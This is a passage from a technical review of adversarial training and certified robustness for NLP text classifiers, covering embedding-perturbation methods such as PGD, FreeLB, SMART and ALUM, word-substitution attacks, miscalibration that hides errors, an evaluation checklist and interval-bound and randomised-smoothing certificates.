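$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(X_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

This is the objective of adversarial training on text, except that a ball replaces the set of allowed edits. The ball contains every vector within distance $\varepsilon$ of $X_i$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum with a short loop:

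1. Look up the embeddings $X$ of a training text and set $\delta$ to zero or to a small random vector.
2. Run the model on $X+\delta$ and compute $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$.
3. Move $\delta$ a fixed distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so that $\delta$ becomes $\delta+\alpha\,g/\|g\|$.
4. If $\delta$ is now longer than $\varepsilon$, shorten it to length $\varepsilon$ without changing its direction. This is the projection.
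5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $K$ steps.
6. Update the weights to lower the loss at $X+\delta$.

Suppose a review consists of one word, whose embedding is $(0.4,\,0.1)$, and the correct label is "positive". The model computes the score $s=3x_1+4x_2$ and gives "positive" the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, two steps of the loop produce these values:

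| Stage | $\delta$ | Length of $\delta$ | Score | Probability of "positive" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| After the first step | (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| After the second step | (−0.24, −0.32) | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| After shortening | (−0.18, −0.24) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The second step makes the model's prediction wrong but moves $\delta$ outside the ball. The loop therefore shortens $\delta$, which makes the prediction barely correct, with a probability of 0.525 for "positive". The weight update then uses the perturbed embedding $(0.22,\,-0.14)$. With a learning rate of 1, it changes the weights from $(3,\,4)$ to about $(3.10,\,3.93)$ and raises the probability of "positive" at that embedding to 0.533.

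In this example the gradient always points in the same direction, so a single step of length 0.3 would have reached the same point. In a neural network the gradient's direction changes from step to step, and several short steps usually reach a higher loss than one long step.

### Penalising a change in the output

The developer can also penalise the model for changing its output under perturbation, whether or not the output is right. The objective for one text becomes

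$$\ell\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(f_\theta(X),f_\theta(X+\delta)\big),\qquad D(p,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. In the example, the perturbation lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.83 to 0.52, which gives a divergence of about 0.21.

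The second term does not contain the correct answer $y$, so this variant, known as virtual adversarial training, can also use unlabelled text. A wrong label does less damage because it affects only the first term. On its own, the second term would favour a model that gives the same output for every text, but the first term prevents that.

In this variant, the loop has to start from a random $\delta$. At $\delta=0$ the two outputs are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, which gives no direction for the first step.

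### Four methods from 2016 to 2020

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, extended adversarial and virtual adversarial training from images to text, using a recurrent network and a single gradient step. They rescaled the word embeddings to a fixed mean and variance, because the model could otherwise make a perturbation of fixed size harmless by learning very large embeddings. On IMDB film reviews, virtual adversarial training with 50,000 additional unlabelled reviews reduced the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%, on par with the best published result.

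Random noise worked less well than any of the adversarial methods. Miyato and colleagues explain that in a space with many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it barely changes the loss. The average IMDB review in their data has 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, so the perturbation has about 61,000 dimensions. At least for small perturbations, a random one typically changes the loss only about 1/250 as much as one of the same length along the gradient.

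Miyato and colleagues intended their method to make the classifier more accurate on ordinary text. They did not present it as a defence, since an attacker would presumably have no access to the embeddings.

Each backward pass that computes the gradient for $\delta$ can also compute the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation, but ordinary PGD training uses the weight gradient only at the final perturbation. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) averages the weight gradients from all $K$ steps and then updates the weights once, so the model learns from $K$ versions of each text.

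Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so FreeLB's loop would otherwise attack a slightly different network at each step. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the same parts off throughout the loop. On RTE, a small entailment dataset, this raised RoBERTa's median accuracy from 87.1% to 88.1%, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training. Across the GLUE tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's average score from 78.3 to 79.4. To measure robustness, they searched for the largest rise in loss within a ball around each text's embeddings. FreeLB reduced this rise, but Zhu and colleagues did not attack the models with altered text.

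*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) used the output penalty instead, with a symmetric version of the divergence for classification and the squared difference for tasks such as sentence similarity, where the output is a number. It also penalised weight updates that moved the model's predictions far from those of its recent versions, because large updates on a small dataset can erase what the model learned in pretraining. With SMART, BERT's accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, but only from 84.5% to 85.6% on the much larger MNLI. This fits the explanation that the method mainly prevents overfitting to small datasets.

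Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, introduced ALUM, which applies the output penalty during pretraining as well. They found this penalty better than penalising errors in pretraining, where several words may fit a hidden position equally well. They dropped SMART's computationally demanding penalty on updates and trained the model in the ordinary way for 500,000 steps before adding perturbations for another 500,000. They computed each perturbation with one gradient step and let it change each number in an embedding by at most 0.00001.

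Because adversarial pretraining takes longer, the researchers also pretrained a second BERT model for 1.6 million ordinary steps. They estimate that an adversarial step takes 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one, so ALUM's training equals about 1.25 million ordinary steps. The comparison therefore slightly favours the second model.

| Test | BERT | BERT with longer ordinary training | BERT with adversarial pretraining |
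|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v1.1 (F1) | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| AddSent (F1) | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| AddOneSent (F1) | 64.8 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| Adversarial NLI (accuracy) | 47.4% | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 39.5% | 40.3% | 44.0% |

ALUM did best on every test, but most of the weakness to distracting sentences remained. The gap between SQuAD and AddSent scores was 30.4 points with ALUM, compared with 33.4 with longer ordinary training.

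Liu and colleagues also continued the pretraining of RoBERTa with ALUM, which raised its accuracy on Adversarial NLI from 49.7% to 57.0%. The lower figure comes from an earlier paper. They found that continued ordinary pretraining brings no gain on MNLI and a sentiment dataset, but they did not test this on Adversarial NLI, so the comparison there is less well controlled.

### Seven kinds of training under attack

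Altinisik and colleagues used their eight sentiment models to compare embedding training with its alternatives. They trained each version of BERT once on film review sentences (MR) and once on full film reviews (IMDB), then attacked all eight models with TextFooler, BAE, A2T and swarm search.

The study used seven methods besides ordinary training. Two add altered text once, before training starts: back-translation, and SSMBA, which masks words and has a language model fill them in. Three run an attack during training: A2T, a version of A2T that takes substitute words from a masked language model, and BERT-Attack. The last two perturb word embeddings using three gradient steps and a radius of 0.003; one penalises errors, and the other penalises changes in the output.

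The success rates in the table are averages over the four attacks, and lower is better. The Yelp columns show accuracy on Yelp reviews after training on MR or on IMDB.

| Training | Attack success, MR | Attack success, IMDB | MR accuracy | Yelp, from MR | IMDB accuracy | Yelp, from IMDB | Minutes on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 63.8% | 85.27% | 87.06% | 93.49% | 91.24% | 79 |
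| SSMBA | 60.3% | 61.0% | 85.24% | 87.72% | 93.49% | 91.17% | 113 |
| Back-translation | 56.5% | 41.6% | 84.96% | 87.77% | 93.44% | 91.50% | 211 |
| A2T | 56.1% | 59.5% | 83.58% | 83.62% | 92.59% | 89.97% | 1,601 |
| A2T, masked model | 57.2% | 49.2% | 83.90% | 81.79% | 92.70% | 89.15% | 1,494 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.1% | 52.6% | 84.61% | 80.41% | 92.63% | 90.04% | 1,495 |
| Embeddings, error | 60.5% | 66.2% | 86.59% | 88.16% | 93.80% | 92.11% | 158 |
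| Embeddings, output | 61.5% | 71.4% | 86.49% | 81.80% | 93.24% | 92.09% | 163 |

Penalising errors on perturbed embeddings gave the best accuracy in all four columns. The gains are small, since the usual MR test set has 1,066 sentences and a 1.3-point gain is about 14 of them, but chance is a less likely explanation because the four columns agree. The output penalty was less reliable, lowering accuracy on Yelp by more than 5 points after training on MR.

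The review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that penalties of this kind usually require less computation than adversarial training but may be weaker against targeted attacks.

In this comparison, the two embedding methods took almost the same time, and the output penalty was the weaker of the two under attack.

Neither embedding method reliably protected against the attacks. On IMDB, both raised the attacks' average success rate compared with ordinary BERT. The effect also varied widely between attacks. On MR, penalising errors reduced A2T's success rate from 33.8% to 20.9%, the lowest of all eight models, but raised TextFooler's from 82.1% to 87.8%. This may be because A2T relies on embedding gradients, which this training tends to reduce, whereas TextFooler does not use them.

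Running an attack during training gave better resistance on both datasets, but it took about 20 times as long as ordinary training on IMDB and lowered accuracy in every case. Accuracy fell most, by 3 to 7 points, when models trained on MR were tested on Yelp. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that wrong labels caused the loss, because some substitutions change the meaning of a review. Training with the A2T attack on IMDB made that attack less successful but raised TextFooler's success rate from 80.6% to 86.5%.

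On IMDB, back-translation had the lowest average attack success rate of all the methods Altinisik and colleagues tested, at 41.6%. This contradicts their conclusion that training on attacks works better than adding altered text beforehand, as back-translation does. Back-translation beat all three attack-based methods against every attack except swarm search, took about an eighth of the time and reduced accuracy by almost nothing. On MR, it did about as well as the attack-based methods. They attribute the IMDB result to the length of the reviews, which allows more varied translations. For long texts, back-translation is therefore worth trying before a slower search-based method.

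They also suggest that embedding training gives better accuracy because it produces more specialised neurons. To test this, they trained the models to label parts of speech and checked whether the neurons most important for each label responded to the right words. For adjectives, the share of matching words rose from 13% to 60% with the error penalty. But the evidence is weak, because the share for past-tense verbs fell from 100% to 0% and each share comes from at most 18 words.

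### Fixed test sets and adaptive attacks

Liu and colleagues concluded that perturbing embeddings improves robustness, while Altinisik and colleagues found that it often does not. The two papers measured robustness differently. Liu and colleagues tested models on fixed examples, and a model that gets better at reading in general will answer more of these correctly. Altinisik and colleagues used attacks, which need to find only one remaining error per text to succeed.

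Suppose training cuts the number of harmful substitutions for each text from 20 to 10. On a fixed set with one altered version of each text, the model may make half as many errors, but a search that can find any of the remaining 10 will still succeed almost every time.

The training also differed, since ALUM perturbed embeddings during pretraining on large amounts of unlabelled text, whereas Altinisik and colleagues perturbed them only while fine-tuning on reviews. Attacking an ALUM model with TextFooler would show which difference matters more.

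### Why a small ball may contain no synonym

Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker who perturbs embeddings is strictly stronger than one who edits text, because the first can produce vectors that no word has. This is true only if the ball also contains the vectors of the replacement words. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of $c$, the distance between them is

$$\sqrt{2-2c}.$$

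Two word vectors of length 1 are 0.45 apart if their similarity is 0.9, the strict threshold that Morris and colleagues derived from human ratings. At TextFooler's threshold of 0.7, they are 0.77 apart. In their robustness test, Zhu and colleagues limited the perturbation to about 1% of the length of $X$. If a text has $n$ words with vectors of length 1, $X$ has length $\sqrt n$ and the limit is $0.01\sqrt n$. Even if the whole perturbation went into one word, the text would need about 2,000 words for the perturbation to reach a synonym at distance 0.45.

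ALUM's limit is even tighter, at 0.00001 for each number in a token's vector. BERT's base model uses 768 numbers per token, so the whole vector moves by less than 0.0003. The similarity thresholds come from synonym-aware embeddings, where distances differ from those in a model's own embeddings, so these figures only indicate the scale.

Training inside a small ball can still help against real word substitutions. It makes the model's output change more slowly near each training text, and this effect may extend beyond the ball, although the training objective doesn't guarantee that it will.

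A larger ball creates a different problem, because it extends equally far in all directions. A ball large enough to include the synonyms of "good" might also include "bad", which was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in Miyato and colleagues' ordinary model. The model would then learn to classify both words as positive.

*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) takes a more favourable view. Its two-dimensional plot of sentence embeddings shows versions with altered characters or words falling inside regions around the originals. But a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the distance between two vectors, so a point can appear inside a region when it is far outside. The paper's experimental results are better evidence. With little training data and noisy text, adversarial training helped much more when developers trained only a small share of a model's weights than when they trained all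 of them.

A developer can also replace the ball with a region built from real synonyms. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) describes one such method, DNE, which trains on mixtures of a word's embedding and those of its synonyms. The region depends on the developer's list of synonyms, and an attacker may use words outside that list.

### Larger perturbations

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, found that training on perturbed embeddings becomes a strong defence when the perturbations are larger. Their version of FreeLB, called FreeLB++, leaves out the projection, so $K$ steps of length $\alpha$ can move $\delta$ as far as $K\alpha$ from its starting point. They also increased the number of steps to 30 for news topics and 10 for film reviews.

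The next table shows accuracy for BERT models. "Attack examples" stands for data augmentation with the output of an attack.

| Training | AG's News, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Attack examples | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
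| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy under attack in three of the four cases and did not lower clean accuracy. The exception was BERT-Attack on news topics, where ordinary FreeLB did slightly better.

A separate experiment supports the explanation that perturbation size matters. When Li and colleagues trained with PGD on news topics and raised the radius from 0.01 to 0.1, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8% to 43.6%. A radius of 1 gave 45.2%, the same as no limit. Altinisik and colleagues used a radius of 0.003, which is smaller than any of these.

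The radius does not explain the whole disagreement. On IMDB, ordinary FreeLB reduced TextFooler's success rate from 88.8% to 68.3% in the experiments by Li and colleagues, while PGD training raised it in those by Altinisik and colleagues. The attacks differed, because Li and colleagues let them change at most 10% of the words in a review and capped the number of queries. A model that needs more changes before it fails will look robust under such limits, even if an unlimited attack would still succeed. Training can also distort the model's probabilities, which these attacks use to choose their changes. This makes successful changes harder to find without making the model more robust.

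Li and colleagues also tested how much DNE depends on its synonym list. Under TextFooler attacks on news topic classification, its accuracy was 44.9% when the developer and the attacker used the same list and 28.7% when they used different ones. FreeLB++ needs no synonym list, which helps when the developer cannot know how an attacker will choose words.

### Robustness and accuracy

In image classification, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Zhu and colleagues cite losses of up to 10% on one standard benchmark and 15% on another. Most of the embedding methods described here instead raised accuracy on ordinary text.

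If two texts have different correct answers and their embeddings are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the balls around them overlap, and the objective trains the model to give both answers at any point in the overlap. If both answers have equal weight, the lowest possible loss at such a point is $\ln 2\approx0.69$, which the model reaches by giving each answer a probability of 0.5. If the balls are small enough not to overlap, the model can in principle satisfy the objective without losing accuracy.

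The experiments by Li and colleagues fit this account. When they raised the PGD radius from 0.01 to 0.1, clean accuracy rose slightly along with accuracy under attack. When they raised FreeLB's radius from 0.1 to 1, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 36.1% to 45.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to 94.9%. Clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps and FreeLB++'s accuracy under attack at 30, and each declined beyond its peak. Li and colleagues suggest that too many steps produce examples unlike the original texts.

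When models lose accuracy after training on attacked text, the cause may be different, such as wrong labels. A developer who trains on embeddings should try several radii and step counts, and choose between them using both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

### Large generative models

Researchers have mostly trained large generative models on perturbed embeddings to prevent harmful outputs. For example, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) uses this training to defend against adversarial prompts. On tasks about meaning, much of the recent work still uses smaller models that do not generate text. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on separating logical form from content, tried FreeLB on one of these smaller models. FreeLB scored 57.53, the same as a penalty on changed outputs,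 which takes less computation. The team dropped FreeLB from the larger version of their system to save time.

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, adapted the approach to make generative models less sensitive to paraphrases. They perturb the values at one of the model's hidden layers instead of the word embeddings. They had noticed that the paraphrases on which Llama-2-13B did worst tended to lie far from the original prompt at such a layer, although the correlation with the drop in quality was only 0.36. Their method, LAP, therefore looks for the largest perturbation that hardly changes the model's loss:

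$$\max_\delta\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad|J_\delta-J_0|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $J_0$ and $J_\delta$ are the losses without and with the perturbation. PGD limits the size of the perturbation and maximises the loss, whereas LAP limits the change in loss and maximises the size. The limit is meant to keep the perturbation close in meaning to the original prompt. It also excludes the perturbations that harm the model most, which are the ones an attack would look for.

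Fu and Barez tested LAP on 100 user requests, each with ten paraphrases that people had checked. GPT-4o mini estimated how likely each response was to beat GPT-4's response to the original request. The worst-case figures below use the lowest estimate for each request.

| Model | Training | Original wording | Average over wordings | Worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.06% | 15.39% | 1.44% |
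| Llama-3-8B | LAP | 12.56% | 15.48% | 1.99% |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.85% | 12.62% | 0.01% |
| Mistral-7B | LAP | 11.05% | 14.05% | 1.59% |

For Llama, the worst-case gain of 0.55 points is about one more win in every 200 requests. Training the same model to give consistent answers to actual paraphrases raised the worst-case win rate further, to 3.09%, but lowered the average to 11.64%. For Mistral, adding paraphrases to the training data did about as well as LAP in the worst case, at 1.64%.

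In a second experiment in the same paper, LAP's worst-case score on Llama-3-8B was 4.98% instead of 1.99%. That difference is several times larger than LAP's gain over ordinary fine-tuning, so the score seems to depend heavily on the run or the settings. LAP helped most clearly after both Llama models were trained further on human preferences. The average score was then 31.5% with LAP and 24.6% without it, but the worst-case scores were still close, at 5.1% and 4.8%.

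## Checking whether a defence works

Some defences stop an attack by disrupting its search instead of correcting the model's errors. The model then looks more robust, but a different search can still find the errors.

Attacks such as TextFooler choose edits by how much each one changes the model's probabilities, so they have no basis for choosing if no single edit changes them noticeably. Researchers first described this problem, known as obfuscated gradients, in image classifiers. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found that it also occurs in text classifiers whose confidence is extremely high or extremely low for all their answers.

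### How extreme confidence hides errors

A classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a number $T$, the temperature, changes how confident the model is. If $l_c$ is the score for label $c$, then

$$P(c\mid x;T)=\frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i\exp(l_i/T)}.$$

A temperature below 1 makes the model more confident, and one above 1 makes it less confident. The highest score stays the highest at any temperature, so the model's answers and its adversarial examples stay the same.

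In this invented example, a model correctly labels a review as negative, and two substitutions together flip the label.

| Text | Lead of "negative" over "positive" | Probability of "negative", $T=1$ | Probability of "negative", $T=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 0.953 | 1 |
| First substitution | 1.8 | 0.858 | 1 |
| Second substitution | 0.9 | 0.711 | 1 |
| Both substitutions | −0.3 | 0.426 | 0.002 |

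At $T=1$, a greedy search can detect that both substitutions help and that the second helps more. At $T=0.05$, the second substitution lowers the probability by about 15 billionths, which single-precision arithmetic rounds away. The search then measures no improvement from either substitution. An attacker can recover the original probabilities by dividing the model's scores by 20.

Raina and colleagues tested this on DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, with short film reviews. Lowering the temperature raised the model's average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98% and its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%. TextFooler's ranking of words by importance had a correlation of only 0.29 with its ranking for the unscaled model. With two labels, temperature cannot change this ranking in exact arithmetic, so rounding probably caused the difference.

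Extreme underconfidence had a smaller effect. It raised accuracy from 17.8% to 21.0% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to 32.2% under DeepWordBug.

### How training can cause it by accident

A developer can make a model overconfident by accident. Raina and colleagues adapted DDi-AT, an adversarial training method for images, to perturb word embeddings. The resulting model was almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. They traced this to a step that rescales every gradient to the same length before each weight update. Replacing this step with the more common practice of shortening only gradients that exceed a limit reduced average confidence on attacked texts from 99.91% to 86.12%.

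The rescaling probably has this effect because examples the model already gets right produce very small gradients, and enlarging those gradients makes the model more and more confident about those examples. Rescaling also made models overconfident after ordinary training, PGD training and ASCC, which perturbs embeddings within mixtures of synonyms.

To restore the attack, Raina and colleagues chose the temperature that maximised the probability of the correct labels on a validation set. They attacked the rescaled model and then tested the altered texts on the original one. The attacker needs the model's scores for this but does not have to retrain the model. The table shows accuracy under attack before and after this correction.

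| Model | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, lower temperature | 54.4% → 17.8% | 59.3% → 20.5% | 65.6% → 21.6% | 37.7% → 31.4% |
| Ordinary training, rescaled gradients | 47.2% → 18.8% | 53.0% → 21.4% | 59.1% → 21.1% | 33.7% → 32.4% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% → 18.4% | 61.1% → 23.1% | 66.7% → 22.9% | 39.2% → 31.8% |
| PGD, rescaled gradients | 58.0% → 17.7% | 64.5% → 25.2% | 67.0% → 25.7% | 39.9% → 33.7% |
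| ASCC, rescaled gradients | 54.3% → 15.1% | 64.0% → 23.5% | 67.4% → 26.8% | 40.0% → 33.6% |

The unmodified model with ordinary training scored 17.8%, 20.4%, 20.1% and 31.4% on the same attacks. Almost all of the apparent gain under the first three attacks was therefore false. Without rescaled gradients, PGD and ASCC showed only small gains, and the correction barely changed them.

The correction did not work on the underconfident model, because the optimisation left its average confidence at about 50%. Searching directly for the temperature at which DeepWordBug succeeded most often brought accuracy under TextFooler back down to 17.8%. This search requires running many attacks, so Raina and colleagues recommend the simpler correction as a minimum for every evaluation.

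They also found that training at a temperature of 200 made models more robust, and that the gain remained after the correction. This training pushes the scores of different labels further apart. Compared with the model in the table's second row, it raised corrected accuracy from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug. Clean accuracy fell by one point.

### A checklist for testing a defence

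1. Use attacks that played no part in training. When Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on DeepWordBug's output, accuracy under that attack rose by 17 points on film reviews, but by only 3 to 6 points under the other three. On tweets labelled by emotion, it rose by 21 points under DeepWordBug and fell slightly under TextFooler and PWWS.
2. Adapt the attack to the defence. If a rewriter cleans the input, the attack should query the rewriter and classifier together. If the model answers by a random vote, the attack should average enough votes to get a steady signal. If the defence relies on a synonym list, the attack should also try words outside it.
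3. Give every model the same constraints and query budget. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler for their BERT-based model on IMDB, compared with 45.3% for FreeLB++. Several of their comparison figures, including that one, match those of Li and colleagues' 2021 benchmark, which limited the share of words an attack could change. Bouri and Saoud used TextFooler's default settings, so the gap may partly reflect the difference in attacks.
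4. Try examples that fool an undefended model. Such examples reduced DDi-AT's accuracy to 48.5% for DeepWordBug, whereas attacking it directly had left 66.7%. A direct attack that does less damage than borrowed examples is probably not searching properly. But correcting the temperature reduced accuracy to 22.9%, so borrowed examples reveal only part of the problem.
5. Report accuracy on clean and out-of-distribution text. A program that labels every review positive scores 50% on balanced data under any attack, which is far better than DeBERTa's 17.8% under TextFooler.
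6. Train with several random seeds. In one version of DDi-AT, accuracy under PWWS averaged 50.6% before correction, with a spread of 21 points between runs. After correction, the average was 28.1% and the spread 2 points.

### Certificates from interval bounds

Even a model that passes all these tests may have errors that no attack has found. Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that no edit in a stated set changes the model's answer on a given text. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model answers correctly and for which the proof succeeds. For one set of allowed edits,

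$$\text{certified accuracy}\le A_{\text{worst}}\le\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace every word with one from a list of up to eight similar words. The median IMDB review then has $10^{31}$ versions, far too many to test. They instead use interval bound propagation to calculate a range that must contain the model's output for every version.

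The calculation is simple for a linear model that adds up word scores and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. The scores below are invented.

| Review | Word | Substitutes | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Truly lovely film" | truly (0.4) | really (0.3), genuinely (0.5) | 0.3 |
| | lovely (1.8) | charming (1.5), pleasant (0.9) | 0.9 |
| | film (0.1) | movie (−0.1), picture (−0.2) | −0.2 |
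| "Mildly amusing film" | mildly (−0.4) | slightly (−0.5), faintly (−0.7) | −0.7 |
| | amusing (0.9) | funny (1.0), droll (0.6) | 0.6 |
| | film (0.1) | movie (−0.1), picture (−0.2) | −0.2 |

"Truly lovely film" scores 2.3, and its lowest possible total is $0.3+0.9-0.2=1.0$, so all 27 versions are positive and the review gets a certificate. "Mildly amusing film" scores 0.6, but its lowest total is $-0.7+0.6-0.2=-0.3$, so it gets no certificate. In this model, the words that give the lowest total also form an adversarial example, "Faintly droll picture".

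In a neural network, the method draws the smallest box around the vectors of a word and its substitutes, which gives every number in the vector a lower bound $\ell_j$ and an upper bound $u_j$. A linear layer with weights $w_{ij}$ and constants $b_i$ then has the lower bounds

$$\ell'_i=b_i+\sum_j\big(\max(w_{ij},0)\,\ell_j+\min(w_{ij},0)\,u_j\big),$$

and exchanging $\ell_j$ and $u_j$ gives the upper bounds. The program repeats this for each layer. The text gets a certificate if the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case.

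Jia and colleagues also trained models to have tight bounds by minimising a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst-case loss. Under adversarial word substitutions, their models were 75% accurate on both IMDB and SNLI. Normally trained models were 8% accurate on IMDB and 41% on SNLI, and models trained with data augmentation were 35% and 71% accurate. Augmentation probably did better on SNLI because SNLI's short hypotheses have far fewer possible substituted versions.

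Training for these bounds can greatly reduce clean accuracy. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, interval training lowered a recurrent network's clean accuracy from 89.1% to 77.6% on IMDB and from 74.7% to 54.3% on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted into ten topics.

### Why the bounds loosen

A box contains many vectors that belong to no word. If a word has the vector $(1,0)$ and its only substitute has $(0,1)$, the two numbers add up to 1 in both cases. But the box also contains $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so the bounds on the sum are 0 and 2. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) starts with a tighter region called a simplex, which contains only weighted averages of the allowed vectors. A linear function on a simplex takes its lowest and highest values at actual word vectors, so in this example both bounds would be 1. The method covers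 character substitutions as well as synonyms.

Later layers add more slack because the method treats their inputs as independent. In an attention layer, the upper bound on one word's weight assumes that this word has its highest score while all others have their lowest, which may not happen in any allowed text. In a linear layer, the width of each output interval is

$$u'_i-\ell'_i=\sum_j|w_{ij}|\,(u_j-\ell_j).$$

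If each output's absolute weights add up to 3, then 12 such layers widen the intervals by a factor of $3^{12}$, or about 530,000, even if the actual outputs hardly change. For this reason, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for interval bounds on BERT.

### Certificates from random votes

Randomised smoothing makes many randomly changed copies of the input, has the model classify each one, and returns the most common answer. It doesn't use bounds on the layers. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes such a method as applicable to any model, because it needs no knowledge of the model's structure.

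SAFER, from 2020, randomly replaces words with others from their synonym lists. If an attacker swaps a word for a listed synonym, the old and new words usually share most of their synonyms, so the random versions of the two texts largely overlap. Suppose every pair of lists has the same length and a 95% overlap. If the attacker changes $r$ words, the share of votes for any label can change by at most

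$$1-0.95^r.$$

If there are two labels and the correct one gets 80% of the votes, changing two words can lower that share by at most 9.75 points, so the correct label keeps its majority. Changing ten words could lower the share by 40 points, so the proof no longer guarantees that majority.

RanMASK, from 2021, hides most of the words at random before each vote. If 10 of 100 words stay visible and an attacker changes 3 words, all the changed words are hidden in

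$$\frac{\binom{97}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}}\approx73\%$$

of the versions. The correct label's share can then fall by at most 27 points, from 80% to 53%, which is still a majority. With four changed words it could fall to 45%. This proof requires no synonym list, since it covers any replacement of up to three words.

In practice the program estimates the share of votes from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated level of confidence. Each answer may take hundreds of runs of the model. The random changes can make ordinary text harder to classify. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased. The paper's own method reached a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp reviews.

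A model with such a proof can still do badly under an ordinary attack. For IMDB reviews attacked with TextFooler, Bouri and Saoud list accuracies of 9.5% for SAFER and 22.0% for RanMASK, compared with 10.3% for a standard BERT. TextFooler's edits may have gone beyond what the certificates cover, or few of the reviews may have had certificates.

### Growth-bound methods

Bouri and Saoud limit how fast a model's output can change. Their growth bound matrix contains, for each output $i$ and input number $j$, an upper bound $M_{ij}$ on the size of the slope anywhere in the allowed range. A perturbation $\delta$ of the embeddings can then change the output $F_i$ by at most

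$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|.$$

Training adds the sum of all the $M_{ij}$ to the loss, so the model learns to respond less strongly to its inputs. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also penalise curvature, the rate at which the slopes change. Their bound adds a second term,

$$\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|,$$

where $T_{ijk}$ bounds the curvature. They describe the result as tighter certified robustness, but the added term is never negative, and the first term is already a valid bound on its own. For a given model, the new bound therefore cannot be tighter than the old one. It could be tighter if it used the actual slopes at the original text instead of the largest possible slopes.

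The main experiments used convolutional networks (CNNs) and BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read text in both directions. The 2025 paper reports 84.3% on IMDB as certified robust accuracy, and the 2026 paper reports 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers. Both figures measure accuracy under swarm search rather than the share of inputs proved robust, so the true certified accuracy could be much lower.

The 2026 paper also measured accuracy under attack only on texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, whereas the 2025 paper sampled test texts at random. Multiplying the 2026 figures by the model's accuracy on unaltered texts makes the two sets of results roughly comparable.

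| Dataset and model | Method | Clean accuracy | Reported accuracy under swarm search | Estimated share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 2025 | 90.2% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| IMDB, CNN | 2026 | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 2025 | 89.6% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 2026 | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 2025 | 72.8% | 67.3% | 67.3% |
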